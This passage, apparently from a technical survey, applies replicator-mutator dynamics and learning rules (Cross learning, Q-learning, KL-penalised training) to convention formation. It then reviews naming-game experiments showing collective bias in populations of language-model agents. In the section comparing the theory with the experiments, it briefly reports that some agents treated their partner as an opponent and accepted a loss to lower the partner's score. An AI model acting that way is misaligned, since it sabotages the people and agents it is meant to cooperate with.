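Mohammadi and colleagues proved that such a cutoff exists whenever one convention has the higher payoff if everyone follows it and the other has the better worst case. If one convention has both advantages, it prevails whatever the agents' attitude to risk. They also considered logit choice, in which agents make an error less often the greater the loss from it, as they value it. The pattern is the same, but in the running example the cutoff rises to about 0.42. Agents with β = 0.35 would therefore end up at A if they erred uniformly and at B if they followed the logit rule.

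Risk-seeking changes how agents value payoffs, but not the payoffs themselves. With β = 1 and 35 percent of the population using A, every agent that reconsiders switches to A, even though A-agents earn 1.4 on average and B-agents earn 2.65. If developers retrain or replace agents according to their earnings, they would tend to remove the risk-seeking agents before the population passed 60 percent A. The result assumes that each agent's attitude to risk stays fixed.

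Mixed attitudes to risk can produce a worse outcome than either convention. In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) used slightly different payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2. Out of 100 agents, 30 are strongly risk-seeking and choose A once more than 2 percent of the population uses it. The other 70 are risk-averse and choose A only above 88 percent. When the first group uses A and the second uses B, no agent has a reason to switch. It takes 3 errors to move from universal B to this split and 28 to return to universal B. Moving from universal A to the split takes 13 errors, and returning to universal A takes 58.

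The split is therefore the only stochastically stable state in this population. Its average payoff is 1.97, compared with 2 at universal B and 4 at universal A. Every agent would prefer universal A, even given its own attitude to risk.

An operator that makes some agents risk-seeking to improve the outcome can cause such a split. In the same game, suppose all agents are initially risk-neutral and the operator raises β to 2 for some of them. If it changes fewer than about 4 percent of a large population, universal B remains the long-run outcome. If it changes between 4 and 33 percent, the population splits and the average payoff falls below 2. The population settles at universal A only if the operator changes more than one third. In a population of 100, the operator must change 34 agents, and making them more risk-seeking does not reduce that number. If it instead adds new risk-seeking agents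 to the original 100, it needs to add 51.

The same conditions are easier to meet in the running example, where more than 20 percent of the agents must be risk-seeking, with β above about 0.59. But the move still requires many errors. If 250 of the 1,000 agents have β = 2 and the rest are risk-neutral, about 120 errors would move the population from universal B to a split in which only the risk-seeking agents use A. Reaching universal A takes about 350 errors, and leaving it takes 400. The operator has changed which convention is stochastically stable, but the switch would take practically forever.

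### Copying and best reply compared

Under best reply, an agent that errs alone goes back at its next revision, so the errors that break a convention have to accumulate faster than agents correct them. Copying needs only one mutant. Its first few descendants can multiply by chance, because agents copy popular behaviours as well as profitable ones and selection is slow to remove the newcomers. The errors therefore enter the two predictions for the running example differently:

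copying: (time at A)/(time at B) ≈ (v/u) · exp(−0.5Ns)

best reply: (time at A)/(time at B) ≈ (v^0.6/u^0.4)^N.

The formula for copying is the earlier one for rare mutation, in which the ratio is proportional to the bias v/u. In the formula for best reply, N appears in the exponents of the error rates. With 1,000 agents, doubling v doubles the ratio under copying but multiplies it by 2^600, or about 4 × 10^180, under best reply. The strength of selection, s, appears only in the copying formula, because an agent that picks the best reply considers which behaviour has the higher payoff but not the size of the difference.

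The two rules also differ in how much bias the better convention needs to hold for an equal share of the time. When u is one in a million, the required ratios of v to u are as follows.

| Agents that choose independently | Copying | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 148 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10²¹ (impossible) | 100 |

For 100 agents and a tenfold bias towards A, the two rules give opposite predictions. The population spends about 86 percent of its time at A under copying, but about 10^60 times as long at B as at A under best reply. Accurately counting how often agents deviate in each direction would not settle which prediction applies.

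Near the required bias, the division of time between the conventions shifts gradually under copying as the bias changes, whereas under best reply a large population spends almost all its time at one convention. With 1,000 agents using best reply and a bias of 90 instead of 100, the population would spend practically no time at A.

Some forms of copying favour the payoff-dominant convention. In Binmore and Samuelson's model, an agent occasionally compares its recent payoff, which is partly random, with a fixed aspiration level. If the payoff falls short, the agent gives up its behaviour and copies a randomly chosen agent, with a small chance of copying wrongly. When the population is large and errors are rare, the convention that prevails is the one whose users have the lower log probability of giving up, averaged over all possible splits of the population between the two conventions.

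This average depends on both the width and the steepness of a basin of attraction. When best-reply agents err together, they carry the population across a basin in one jump, so only the width matters. Copying agents have to cross it step by step against selection, so steepness matters too. If users almost never abandon a convention when everyone follows it, its basin is very steep at that end, which can make up for a smaller width.

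Suppose that agents in the running example give up with a probability proportional to 4 minus their average payoff. This probability is proportional to 4(1 − x) for A-agents and to 1 + x for B-agents. The average logarithms of these two probabilities are equal, so neither convention has the advantage. If agents also give up occasionally for reasons unrelated to payoff, B prevails. But if an A-agent earned 0.1 instead of 0 from a mismatch, and agents hardly ever gave up for other reasons, A would prevail even though B would still be clearly risk-dominant.

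*Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) extends the analysis to games with any finite number of behaviours and gives conditions under which a single equilibrium prevails. Van Damme and Weibull point to a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which the payoff-dominant convention wins in the long run even when it is not risk-dominant.

Selection among revision rules only partly settles which rule to assume. Binmore and Samuelson asked whether a population that uses one rule from their family can resist invasion by another. Under some conditions, the rules that resist invasion lead to the risk-dominant convention, as best reply does. In other cases the copying and best-reply models still give different predictions, so a prediction for a population of agents has to start from evidence about how those agents revise.

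## Whether learning agents follow the replicator-mutator equation

In models of copying and best reply, an agent uses one convention at a time. An agent that learns from reward usually has a probability of using each convention, and every payoff it receives shifts those probabilities a little. Under some learning rules, the probabilities follow the replicator equation or the replicator-mutator equation, although no agent copies or replaces another.

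### Selection inside one learner

The simplest rule of this kind is Cross learning, which J. G. Cross proposed in 1973. Let x be the probability that the learner uses A, and let θ be a small step size. If the learner uses A and earns a payoff f, x rises by θ(1 − x)f. If it uses B and earns f, x falls by θxf. It needs to know only its own action and payoff. Since it uses A with probability x and B with probability 1 − x, the expected change in x is

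x · θ(1 − x)f_A − (1 − x) · θx f_B = θx(1 − x)(f_A − f_B).

This is the replicator equation, with time measured in units of 1/θ updates. If the learner's partners also use A with probability x, the payoff difference in the running example is 5x − 3, so the tipping share is again 60 percent.

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that the learner's actual path, not just its average, approaches the solution of the equation as the steps become small, because good and bad luck largely cancel before x has moved far. The working-paper version gives conditions for this result. When they fail, the limit also includes a second effect called probability matching.

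The result covers any fixed, finite period, but not the indefinite future. Suppose θ is 0.1 and a learner that uses A 1 percent of the time meets only B-users. Each time it chooses B, it earns 3 and x shrinks by 30 percent, so the chance that it ever uses A again is about 3 percent. A behaviour that has disappeared does not come back, as in a population without mutation.

### Exploration in Q-learning

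Q-learning keeps an estimate of each action's payoff and moves it towards the payoffs received. With softmax exploration, the learner picks an action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the estimate and τ, the temperature, sets how much it explores. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, in the survey *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, give the corresponding equation for two actions. Apart from a constant factor for speed, it is

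dx/dt = x(1 − x){(f_A − f_B)/τ − ln[x/(1 − x)]}.

The first term is selection. The second comes from the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. This second term pushes x towards one half, much as equal mutation rates do.

Ordinary Q-learning fits this equation only approximately because it updates only its value estimate for the action just taken, and so learns more slowly about rare actions. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning corrects for this by dividing the step size by the action's probability. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) presents the equation as the exact limit of the adjusted rule. Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) object in *Mutation-bias learning* that the original papers offer only an intuitive derivation. Convergence proofs exist for two-player, two-action games, but they start from the equation, so they don't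 show whether the algorithm follows it.

*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) shows that the equation for such games can have three resting points when exploration is below a critical level and one when it is above. In the running example, the critical temperature is about 0.73 if all learners behave alike. Above that temperature the A state no longer exists, so undirected exploration removes the better convention, as undirected mutation did.

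Garrido-Merchán argues that more data, a larger network or a better learning rate will not stop exploring learners from selecting the risk-dominant convention, and that they need a separate device, such as leniency. A lenient learner, as Bloembergen and colleagues describe it, collects several payoffs for each action and learns only from the highest. In the running example, this gives A's occasional 4 more weight than its frequent 0. Learning from the better of two payoffs lowers the tipping share from 60 to 45 percent, and using the best of three lowers it to 36 percent. Like the risk-seeking agents described earlier, lenient learners may choose A while it still earns less on average.

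### Mutation-bias learning

Bauer, West and colleagues took the opposite route and designed a learning rule to match the replicator-mutator equation. They add one term to Cross learning. After each play, the probability of every action h also changes by

θM(c_h − x_h),

where M is the strength of mutation and c is a fixed set of probabilities, none of them zero, towards which mutation pulls the policy. With two actions, and c as the target for A, the limit for small steps in the running example is

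dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5x − 3) + M(c − x).

The last term equals v(1 − x) − ux if v = Mc and u = M(1 − c). The equation is then the earlier one with s = 1, so the earlier thresholds apply. The A state disappears when M exceeds about 0.56 if c is 0.5, and about 0.27 if c is 0.2, where mutation favours B four to one.

Bauer and colleagues proved that, over any finite period, the probability that the learner stays within any chosen distance of the equation's solution approaches 1 as θ shrinks. The proof accounts for randomness in the payoffs of individual plays, whereas many earlier analyses gave the learner expected payoffs. They also proved that in stable games, which include all zero-sum games, the learner returns to any chosen neighbourhood of the Nash equilibrium infinitely often, given suitable M and θ.

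Coordination games aren't stable in this sense, because a behaviour in them becomes more profitable as it spreads. But an earlier paper by Bauer and colleagues, which does apply to these games, shows that there is a stable state near any equilibrium where every agent would lose by deviating, provided mutation is weak enough. This holds whatever the bias in mutation, and conventions A and B are both equilibria of this kind. With a fixed step size, a long enough run of chance outcomes could still move the learner from one convention to the other.

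The experiments compared the rule with frequency-adjusted Q-learning, a softmax version of mutation-bias learning, and a method that learns faster when it is losing. In matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other to differ, all four came close to the equilibrium, though mutation-bias learning was the slowest, at about 500,000 steps. All four also succeeded in rock-paper-scissors with three options, but only mutation-bias learning succeeded reliably with nine. In a three-player version of matching pennies, all four seemed to end up cycling. The equation predicts this failure, since its equilibrium in that game is unstable when mutation is weak.

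None of these games has two competing conventions, so the experiments support the link between the rule and the equation but don't test lock-in. Bauer and colleagues also left out proximal policy optimisation, a method often used to train language models, because it is much harder to analyse.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers who train a language model on rewards often add a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Let r be the probability that the reference model uses A, and β the weight of the penalty. The learner then maximises

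x f_A + (1 − x) f_B − β{x ln(x/r) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − r)]}.

The expression in braces is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when x equals r and grows as the two policies move apart. Write L(x) for ln[x/(1 − x)], the log-odds of using A. If the learner takes its partners' behaviour as given, the slope of its objective is f_A − f_B − β[L(x) − L(r)]. Suppose that all agents learn in this way and share the same x. If they follow the slope at the replicator equation's speed, then

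dx/dt = x(1 − x){5x − 3 − β[L(x) − L(r)]}.

Ordinary gradient ascent on the log-odds multiplies the speed by another factor of x(1 − x) but doesn't change the resting points or their stability. Softmax Q-learning is the special case in which r is one half and β is the temperature. For any other r, the penalty pulls towards the convention that is more likely under the reference model, so it acts like asymmetric mutation.

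Between 0 and 1, the population rests where

βL(x) − 5x = βL(r) − 3.

The right-hand side does not depend on x. The slope of the left-hand side is β/[x(1 − x)] − 5, which is at least 4β − 5 because x(1 − x) is at most 1/4. If the penalty weight β is above 1.25, the left-hand side rises throughout and equals the right-hand side at only one value of x. Two stable states are therefore possible only if β is below 1.25. The left-hand side then rises, falls and rises again, and whether it equals the right-hand side at one value of x or three depends on the reference preference.

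| Penalty weight β | Both conventions survive if the reference model uses A |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | between 0.3% and 99.998% of the time |
| 0.5 | between 31% and 94% |
| 1 | between 58.5% and 65.8% |
| 1.25 or more | never |

The A state does not exist below each range, and the B state does not exist above it. With a weight of 0.5 and a reference model that uses A 20 percent of the time, agents will move to B even if they all start at A. Language models have measurable preferences between options with equal payoffs, so r will rarely be exactly one half. The weights are in units of payoff, so multiplying all rewards by ten would raise the limit to 12.5.

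Training normally starts from the reference model, where the penalty is zero. The direction in which the policy first moves therefore depends only on whether r is above 60 percent, and the policy keeps moving that way until it reaches a resting point. A model that starts by using A 55 percent of the time will move towards B under any penalty weight. If the developer then makes the trained model the new reference, the next round moves it further towards B. Garrido-Merchán describes a method for games that uses a slowly moving reference, or anchor, to reach an equilibrium of the unpenalized game. In a game with two conventions, that equilibrium can be the inferior convention.

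The derivation assumes that the learners adapt to one another. A learner trained against partners whose behaviour is fixed has only one stable policy at any positive penalty weight, so without this mutual adaptation the two conventions could not both be stable. The derivation also assumes that each agent is rewarded for its own payoff. If a developer instead trains one shared policy on the average payoff of both partners, 10x − 4 replaces 5x − 3. The tipping share then falls to 40 percent, and two stable states are possible up to a weight of 2.5. The better convention becomes easier to reach because the policy is also rewarded for how its use of A affects its partner's payoff.

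### Where the penalty differs from mutation

True mutation brings A back at rate v even when nobody uses it. The pull of the penalty contains the factor x(1 − x), so it vanishes at a share of exactly zero. Just above zero, the pull is strong in proportion to the few A-users left, because the logarithm grows without limit. It stops the decline of A at a share of roughly

[r/(1 − r)] · e^(−3/β).

When r is one half, this floor is about 0.25 percent for a weight of 0.5, but only about one in 10 trillion for a weight of 0.1. Unbiased mutation with M = 0.1 would leave 1.7 percent of agents using A, whereas a penalty this weak produces practically no trials of A in training. The learner therefore gets no chance to discover that A yields a high reward when partners also use it.

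Because of the logarithm, an extreme reference preference also has a stronger effect than an extreme mutation bias. Mutation with M below 0.2 cannot remove either convention, whatever its direction, but a penalty weight of only 0.1 removes the A state if the reference model uses A less than about once in 3.6 million messages. A new format that hardly appears in the model's earlier training could easily be that rare. Such a model could not keep using A even if it had been trained to use it and all its partners used it.

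### One policy or many agents

The same equation can describe a learner that uses A 70 percent of the time and a population in which 70 percent of agents always use A. But if every agent is a learner, the average share of A is not enough to predict what happens. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, studied a population of Cross learners and followed the whole distribution of their policies, with the replicator equation as a special case. If 1,000 Cross learners each use A with probability 0.7, all of them will tend to move towards A. If 700 always use A and 300 always use B, the average is the same, but their policies don't change because no agent ever tries the other format.

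Drift also has a different source in a single learner, where it comes from the finite number of plays behind each update rather than the finite number of agents in a population. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) simulates this effect with two learners that update after every five plays. They follow a noisy path instead of the smooth one that the equation predicts.

In the running example, a Cross learner that plays against copies of itself with a step size of about 0.03 produces as much noise relative to selection, at an even split, as a population of 1,000 agents. Averaging ten plays before each update reduces the noise as much as dividing the step size by ten. A developer that trains one model on millions of exchanges may therefore see hardly any drift, even though only one policy is learning. As noted earlier, identical copies increase drift when they all make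 the same choice, but this does not apply when each copy draws its choice separately from a shared mixed policy.

### Large steps, several learners and memory

Many learning models that proceed in separate steps have the replicator equation as their limit. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) points out that the equation's predictions are plausible for these models only if the steps are small enough. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) also found that a process with large steps can behave very differently from its smooth limit. In the running example, if a Cross learner with a step size of 0.2 has a 70 percent probability of using A, but uses B once and earns 2 from an A-user, its probability of using A falls to 42 percent, well below the tipping share. With a step size of 0.01, it would fall only to 68.6 percent.

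When two learners have separate policies, each needs its own equation. If the first uses A with probability x and the second with probability y, then x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(5y − 3) and y at the rate y(1 − y)(5x − 3). If the first starts at 90 percent A and the second at 25 percent, their average is 57.5 percent, but both end up using A because the second changes its policy faster. If both started at 57.5 percent, they would end up using B.

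Learners may also follow different rules. According to *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, even a very small chance of using another learning rule can lead a population to a different equilibrium. Without mutation, this can't happen in the running example as long as everyone responds to the same average payoffs, because with only two options and one shared x, every rule that favours the option with the higher payoff moves the population in the same direction.

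Memory can change the strategies and payoffs in a game. The agents in Bauer and colleagues' experiments remember nothing about earlier rounds, whereas a language model can read the conversation so far. Suppose that partners in the running example meet ten times, and that some agents start with A and then copy the format their partner used last, while the others always use B. Two copying agents earn 40 each over the ten meetings, and two agents that always use B earn 30 each. When the two types meet, the copying agent earns 27 and its partner 29. The tipping share falls from 60 to about 21 percent, because the two types now mismatch only in their first meeting. The replicator equation still applies, but to these two rules and their ten-meeting payoffs.

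The error introduced by function approximation is harder to correct. The equations above assume that the learner can adjust its probability of using A independently of its other behavior. A language model computes all its choices from the same parameters, so training on one task can change the format it uses in another. In the format game, such a change is mutation, but its rate and direction depend on everything else in the training data. None of the convergence results above covers this case, so for trained language models the replicator-mutator equation is an approximation that needs testing.

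### A designed system

Engineers have also used the equation to analyse systems they control. *TacoMAS* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents that reorganises itself while working on a single question. The team starts with five roles, such as planner and verifier. After every round, a judging model scores each agent's contribution, and a controlling model adds advice to the agent's memory. Every second round, the controller may also replace agents and change who sends messages to whom. On four benchmarks, the system's accuracy averaged 13.3 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method.

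Xu and colleagues treat the memory updates as selection and the reorganisations as mutation. They prove that the team's expected distance from a set of locally best configurations shrinks by a constant fraction at each step until noise prevents further progress, assuming that a reorganisation is more likely than not to improve what the team can achieve. The controller chooses reorganisations for their expected benefit, so they are not mutation in the strict sense.

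The proof also relies on selection raising the team's average payoff, apart from noise, whenever the organisation stays fixed. This need not hold when payoffs are frequency-dependent. In the running example, the average payoff falls as selection reduces A's share of the population from just below 60 percent to 40 percent. Even if the theorem held there, universal B would count as locally best, because any small move away from it lowers the average payoff. A team could therefore converge in the theorem's sense and still be locked into an inferior convention.

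As a check, Xu and colleagues measured how the agents' average contribution score changed from one round to the next. It rose on average on all four benchmarks, though the chance of a rise in any one round was close to one half. This fits a system that improves with feedback, but many processes besides replicator dynamics would produce the same pattern. TacoMAS also clears its working memory after each question, so a convention that forms within a team cannot persist. When users copy one another's agents, by contrast, a convention can spread and last without a controller evaluating whether it is good.

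## Convention experiments in which both options pay the same

A language model has no explicit rule for choosing between conventions, so only experiments can show whether a population of models behaves as the theory predicts. Most of these experiments use the naming game, in which agents try to agree on a word and get the same payoff whichever word they agree on. No convention can therefore be inferior in payoff, but the game can still show whether agents form conventions without retraining and what decides between two equally good ones.

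### The naming game

The AI researcher Luc Steels introduced the naming game in 1995 to study how a shared vocabulary can arise without a central authority. In its simplest form, each agent keeps a list of words. Two agents meet at random, and one, the speaker, says a word from its list or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer's list contains the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it. The number of words in circulation first grows and then shrinks until only one word, determined by chance, is left.

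Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, adapted a coordination game that researchers had used with human participants. Two randomly paired agents pick a word at the same time from a fixed list, and each then sees the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent is a language model whose prompt contains the rules, the list of words in random order and a record of the agent's last five interactions. The model's weights never change, so an agent can learn only from that record. The prompt describes a game between two players and does not mention a population.

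If a share x of the population uses word A, an A-user earns 150x − 50 on average and a B-user earns 100 − 150x. The difference, 150(2x − 1), is zero at x = 1/2, so the tipping share is 50 percent. Neither word is payoff-dominant or risk-dominant, and agreement on either gives every agent 100 points per interaction.

### Collective bias

Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. In the main experiment, populations of 24 agents chose from ten letters. Populations of every model eventually agreed on one letter, and all except those of Llama 2 did so within 15 rounds of 24 interactions each. Llama 3 populations also reached agreement when there were 200 agents, and when they could choose from all 26 letters.

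When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they favoured A from the start, and the population always settled on it. But some letters also won more often than others in populations whose agents had no significant preference at their first choice. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to Q and M. None of the four models significantly preferred either letter when its memory was empty, yet M won most of the runs. They call this collective bias, with M as the strong convention and Q as the weak one.

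They also measured how stable each convention was by filling every agent's memory with one letter and then adding a committed minority that always used the other.

| Model | Runs that ended on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
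| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The evidence of collective bias is weak for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its populations split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time. Overturning either letter also took the same number of committed agents. Llama 3 populations that chose between F and J split 24 to 16, which is even easier to explain by chance.

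The critical mass, meaning the smallest committed group that overturns a convention, ranged from 2 to 67 percent of the population. For every model but Llama 3, the researchers counted only changes that happened within 30 rounds, so smaller groups might succeed in a longer experiment. Llama 3.1 populations left Q without any committed agents. Ashery and colleagues found that they moved to M immediately when every memory was full of Q. Universal Q was never stable for this model, so the move was not a chance escape from a metastable state.

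After one interaction, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always used the letter its partner had just used. It kept its own letter 99.4 percent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 percent of the time after a mismatch. With this rule alone, two mismatched agents would swap letters, and the shares of Q and M would hardly change. Both the bias and agreement therefore depend on how agents respond to longer histories.

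With longer histories, the agents do not treat the two letters alike. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 percent of the time. After the mirror-image history, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. By the third interaction, the overall chance of choosing M had risen from 51 to 56 percent. M then appears more often in other agents' memories, which makes them more likely to choose it too. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, cannot be the only cause of such biases, because a version of Llama 3.1 without it also developed a bias between two random strings after a neutral start.

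### Group size and the direction of bias

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents. (Flint appears as Ashery in the earlier study.) Querying a language model for every choice is too expensive with thousands of agents, so they replaced the models with tables of probabilities. With two words and room for five interactions, an agent can have (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365 different memories. The researchers prompted the model with each memory and recorded how likely it was to answer with each word. Simulated agents then drew their words from these probabilities.

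Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same paper, checked this method against answers the models generated. For Phi-4 with a memory of three interactions, they collected 1,000 answers for each of 64 full memories. The two methods differed significantly for four of the 64 memories, where chance alone would produce about three differences. Simulated and real populations also behaved much alike in the three combinations of model and word pair that the researchers compared.

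The main study covered GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. All agents in a population used the same model, with the payoffs of the earlier study. The eleven word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "short" and "tall", came from research on social bias in language models. With 24 agents, interaction changed the preference of a single agent in three ways:

- It amplified a preference. Agents that already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" agreed on it even more often.
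- It created one. Agents that were neutral between "White" and "African" usually agreed on "African".
- It reversed one. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" at first, but their populations settled on "gay".

Models with nearly the same initial preference could end up with opposite conventions. When the options were "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations favoured "her", while GPT and Llama populations favoured "his". Testing one agent with an empty memory therefore does not reliably predict which convention a population of such agents will favour.

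For every model and word pair, the favoured word won more often in larger groups, and above some size every population that reached agreement chose it. That size was 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 60 percent of runs ended on "African" with 3 agents, 72 percent with 10, 98 percent with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. The reversal from "straight" to "gay" in Llama populations appeared only with 6 or more agents.

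Flint and colleagues call these effects collective misalignment, meaning a gap between what single agents prefer and what the population does. The agents lose nothing by settling on the weak word, though people may still care which word they adopt.

The results held for other memory lengths and sampling temperatures, and when the reward and the penalty were equal. In a version where agents also exchanged short explanations, the created biases again grew with group size. However, the main experiments required each model to answer before giving its reasons, and agents that reason first might choose differently.

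### Which agreements are stable

For a very large population, Flint and colleagues derived an equation that leaves out chance. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that leave memory k, since every interaction adds a new entry. The double sum counts all the meetings that produce memory k. This probability depends only on how likely the two agents are to choose each word. If q(i) is the chance that an agent with memory i picks A, then both pick A with probability q(i)q(j), and the first agent's new entry records a match on A.

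Universal agreement on A is a resting point if an agent that remembers only A always chooses A. It is stable if stray uses of B die out, and unstable if each stray use leads on average to more than one further use of B. The results below, for the 44 combinations of four models and eleven word pairs, are based on the preprint's eigenvalues, which measure how fast small departures from agreement grow or shrink.

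| Stable agreements | Combinations | What a large population does |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | 32 | Settles on the word whose basin of attraction contains the starting point |
| One word | 8 | Settles on that word |
| Neither word | 1 | Keeps using both words |
| Borderline | 3 | Depends on effects that the eigenvalues do not capture |

Stability depends heavily on the model. Both agreements are stable for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4, but for only two pairs with Llama. Neither agreement is stable in only one combination, Llama with "less" and "more", and large populations did fail to agree there.

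Multistability is therefore common in these populations, even though large ones always choose the same word. They do so because every run started with empty memories, and a large population that starts from the same point always enters the same basin of attraction. The equation predicts that a large population whose memories started full of the weak word would keep that word in 32 of the 44 combinations.

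*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) classes the shared word in large groups as "social scaffolding" and not a norm, because repeated runs no longer produce different words. But Lewis's definition requires an alternative that people would have followed if the others had, and a second stable agreement is such an alternative even if groups that start with empty memories never reach it. The paper's argument therefore holds only for the combinations with a single stable agreement.

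### Comparison with the replicator-mutator model

| Part of the theory | Replicator-mutator model | Language models in the naming game |
|---|---|---|
| State of the population | Share of agents using A | Shares of agents with each of 1,365 memories |
| Selection | Better-paid behaviours spread by copying or replacement | Agents respond to their recent partners, and payoffs appear only as text in the prompt |
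| Mutation | Constant rates u and v | A chance of choosing the less expected word that depends on the memory |
| Drift | Random copying in a finite population | Random pairing and random choices in a finite population |

Agents in the naming game never copy a better-paid agent, and the two partners always receive the same payoff. They are closer to agents that choose the best reply to a small sample. When every word pays the same, the best reply to five remembered partners is the word that most of them used. Language models follow this rule only roughly. Ashery and colleagues report that some agents treated the partner as an opponent and accepted a loss to reduce the partner's score.

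The largest difference concerns mutation. If two words pay the same, the replicator-mutator equation treats them alike except for their mutation rates, u and v, so any bias in the outcome must come from unequal rates or an unequal start. Suppose u and v are constants and an agent with an empty memory prefers the word they favour. The starting point and mutation would then favour the same word, so the model could amplify the initial bias but not reverse it. The minimal naming game has the same limitation. Flint and colleagues found that giving its agents a fixed preference reproduced only amplification.

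A simple example shows how a preference that depends on memory can do more. Suppose that agents remember the words of their last five partners and use the majority word, with one exception. If three partners used Q and two used M, an agent still picks M one time in five. When a share x of the population uses M, the chance that an agent picks M is then

10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵ + 2x²(1 − x)³.

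The first three terms add up to the chance that most of the five used M, and the last covers the exception. Setting this sum equal to x gives a tipping share of about 42 percent. If agents pick each letter half the time at first, a large population starts above the tipping share and always moves to M. M still wins if they pick it only 45 percent of the time at first, even though the other letter starts with the majority.

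Both agreements are stable in this example because an agent that remembers one M and four Qs picks Q. If it picked M more than one time in five with that memory, each stray M would lead to more than one other M, and agreement on Q would be unstable. Agents that are neutral when their memory is empty can therefore produce both the multistable cases and those with one stable agreement.

In the replicator-mutator equation, mutation towards A adds v(1 − x), which is largest when nobody uses A. The bias in the example is zero when nobody uses A and strongest when the population is divided. It therefore shifts the tipping share much as a difference in payoffs would, without moving the two states in which everyone agrees. Measuring how often agents deviate at one convention, or before the game begins, would not reveal this bias.

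Some biases in the real models resemble asymmetric mutation. After two successive matches on Q, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 1.1 percent of the time, while after two on M they picked Q 0.1 percent of the time. Bergin and Lipman considered this kind of state-dependent error rate. Both letters had the same payoff, so neither the loss from a mistake nor dissatisfaction with current earnings can explain the difference.

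Drift has much the same role in the experiments as in the theory. In the example with a tipping share of 42 percent, the first choices of 24 neutral agents fall below that share 27 percent of the time, so a small group may well end up using Q. With 1,000 agents, this happens roughly once in ten million runs. The group size at which outcomes become predictable depends on how far the starting point is from the tipping share, which may explain why that size varies so much between models and word pairs.

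The experiments do not test the theory's predictions about switching times. Each run ended once 98 percent of the last 3N interactions were matches, or after 1,000 rounds, so the researchers recorded which convention a population reached first but not how long it would have lasted. (*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the same probabilities on networks, in runs of up to 100,000 rounds.) The equation treats agreement as permanent because it assumes that agents have zero chance of deviating once the population agrees. But the formula that converts a model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so each agreement is metastable at best, though the switching time may be enormous.

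### The data-leakage objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections to the first study. They argued that its code cuts an agent's list down to the matching word after a success, which makes later matches on that word more likely by construction. Their main objection was that the models' training data probably include research on coordination games, so agents may be reproducing published results. Their choices would then look the same as if they had developed a convention themselves.

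To test this, Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked each of them ten times what theory it resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. The models were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg think that disguising the words would not help, because a model could still recognise the structure of the game. They suggest inventing a completely new game, but doubt that the problem can be solved without strict control over the training data.

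Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defended the update rule as a standard part of the naming game. They also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. If agents followed the models' advice and kept the first successful word for good, different pairs would settle on different words and the population would never agree. They argued that leakage also cannot explain why populations favour one of two equivalent words, or why Llama 3.1 populations abandon agreement on Q.

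The objection about the code does not apply to the later study by Flint and colleagues, in which a full memory drops its oldest entry and both words are always available. The reply's best argument on leakage is the bias between words, since nothing in the theory of coordination games favours M over Q. Its argument from committed minorities is weaker. Flint Ashery and colleagues claim that an agent that knew the optimal strategy would keep to the established word, but an agent that knows the game and responds to its last five partners' choices would also switch once enough of them used the other word.

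The agents' tendency to coordinate may come from published research in their training data. This possibility matters a good deal for conclusions about people or about games absent from that data, but less for predicting what deployed agents will do, because they are trained on similar text.

### Results with newer models

The models in both studies date from 2023 to early 2025 and are several generations old. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran the naming game on a wider set of models, and nearly all of them reached agreement. The slowest, Qwen2.5-7B, reached it in only two of three runs. Every model that converged was faster than the minimal naming game, which takes a median of 2,076 interactions, and the fastest was 28 times faster.

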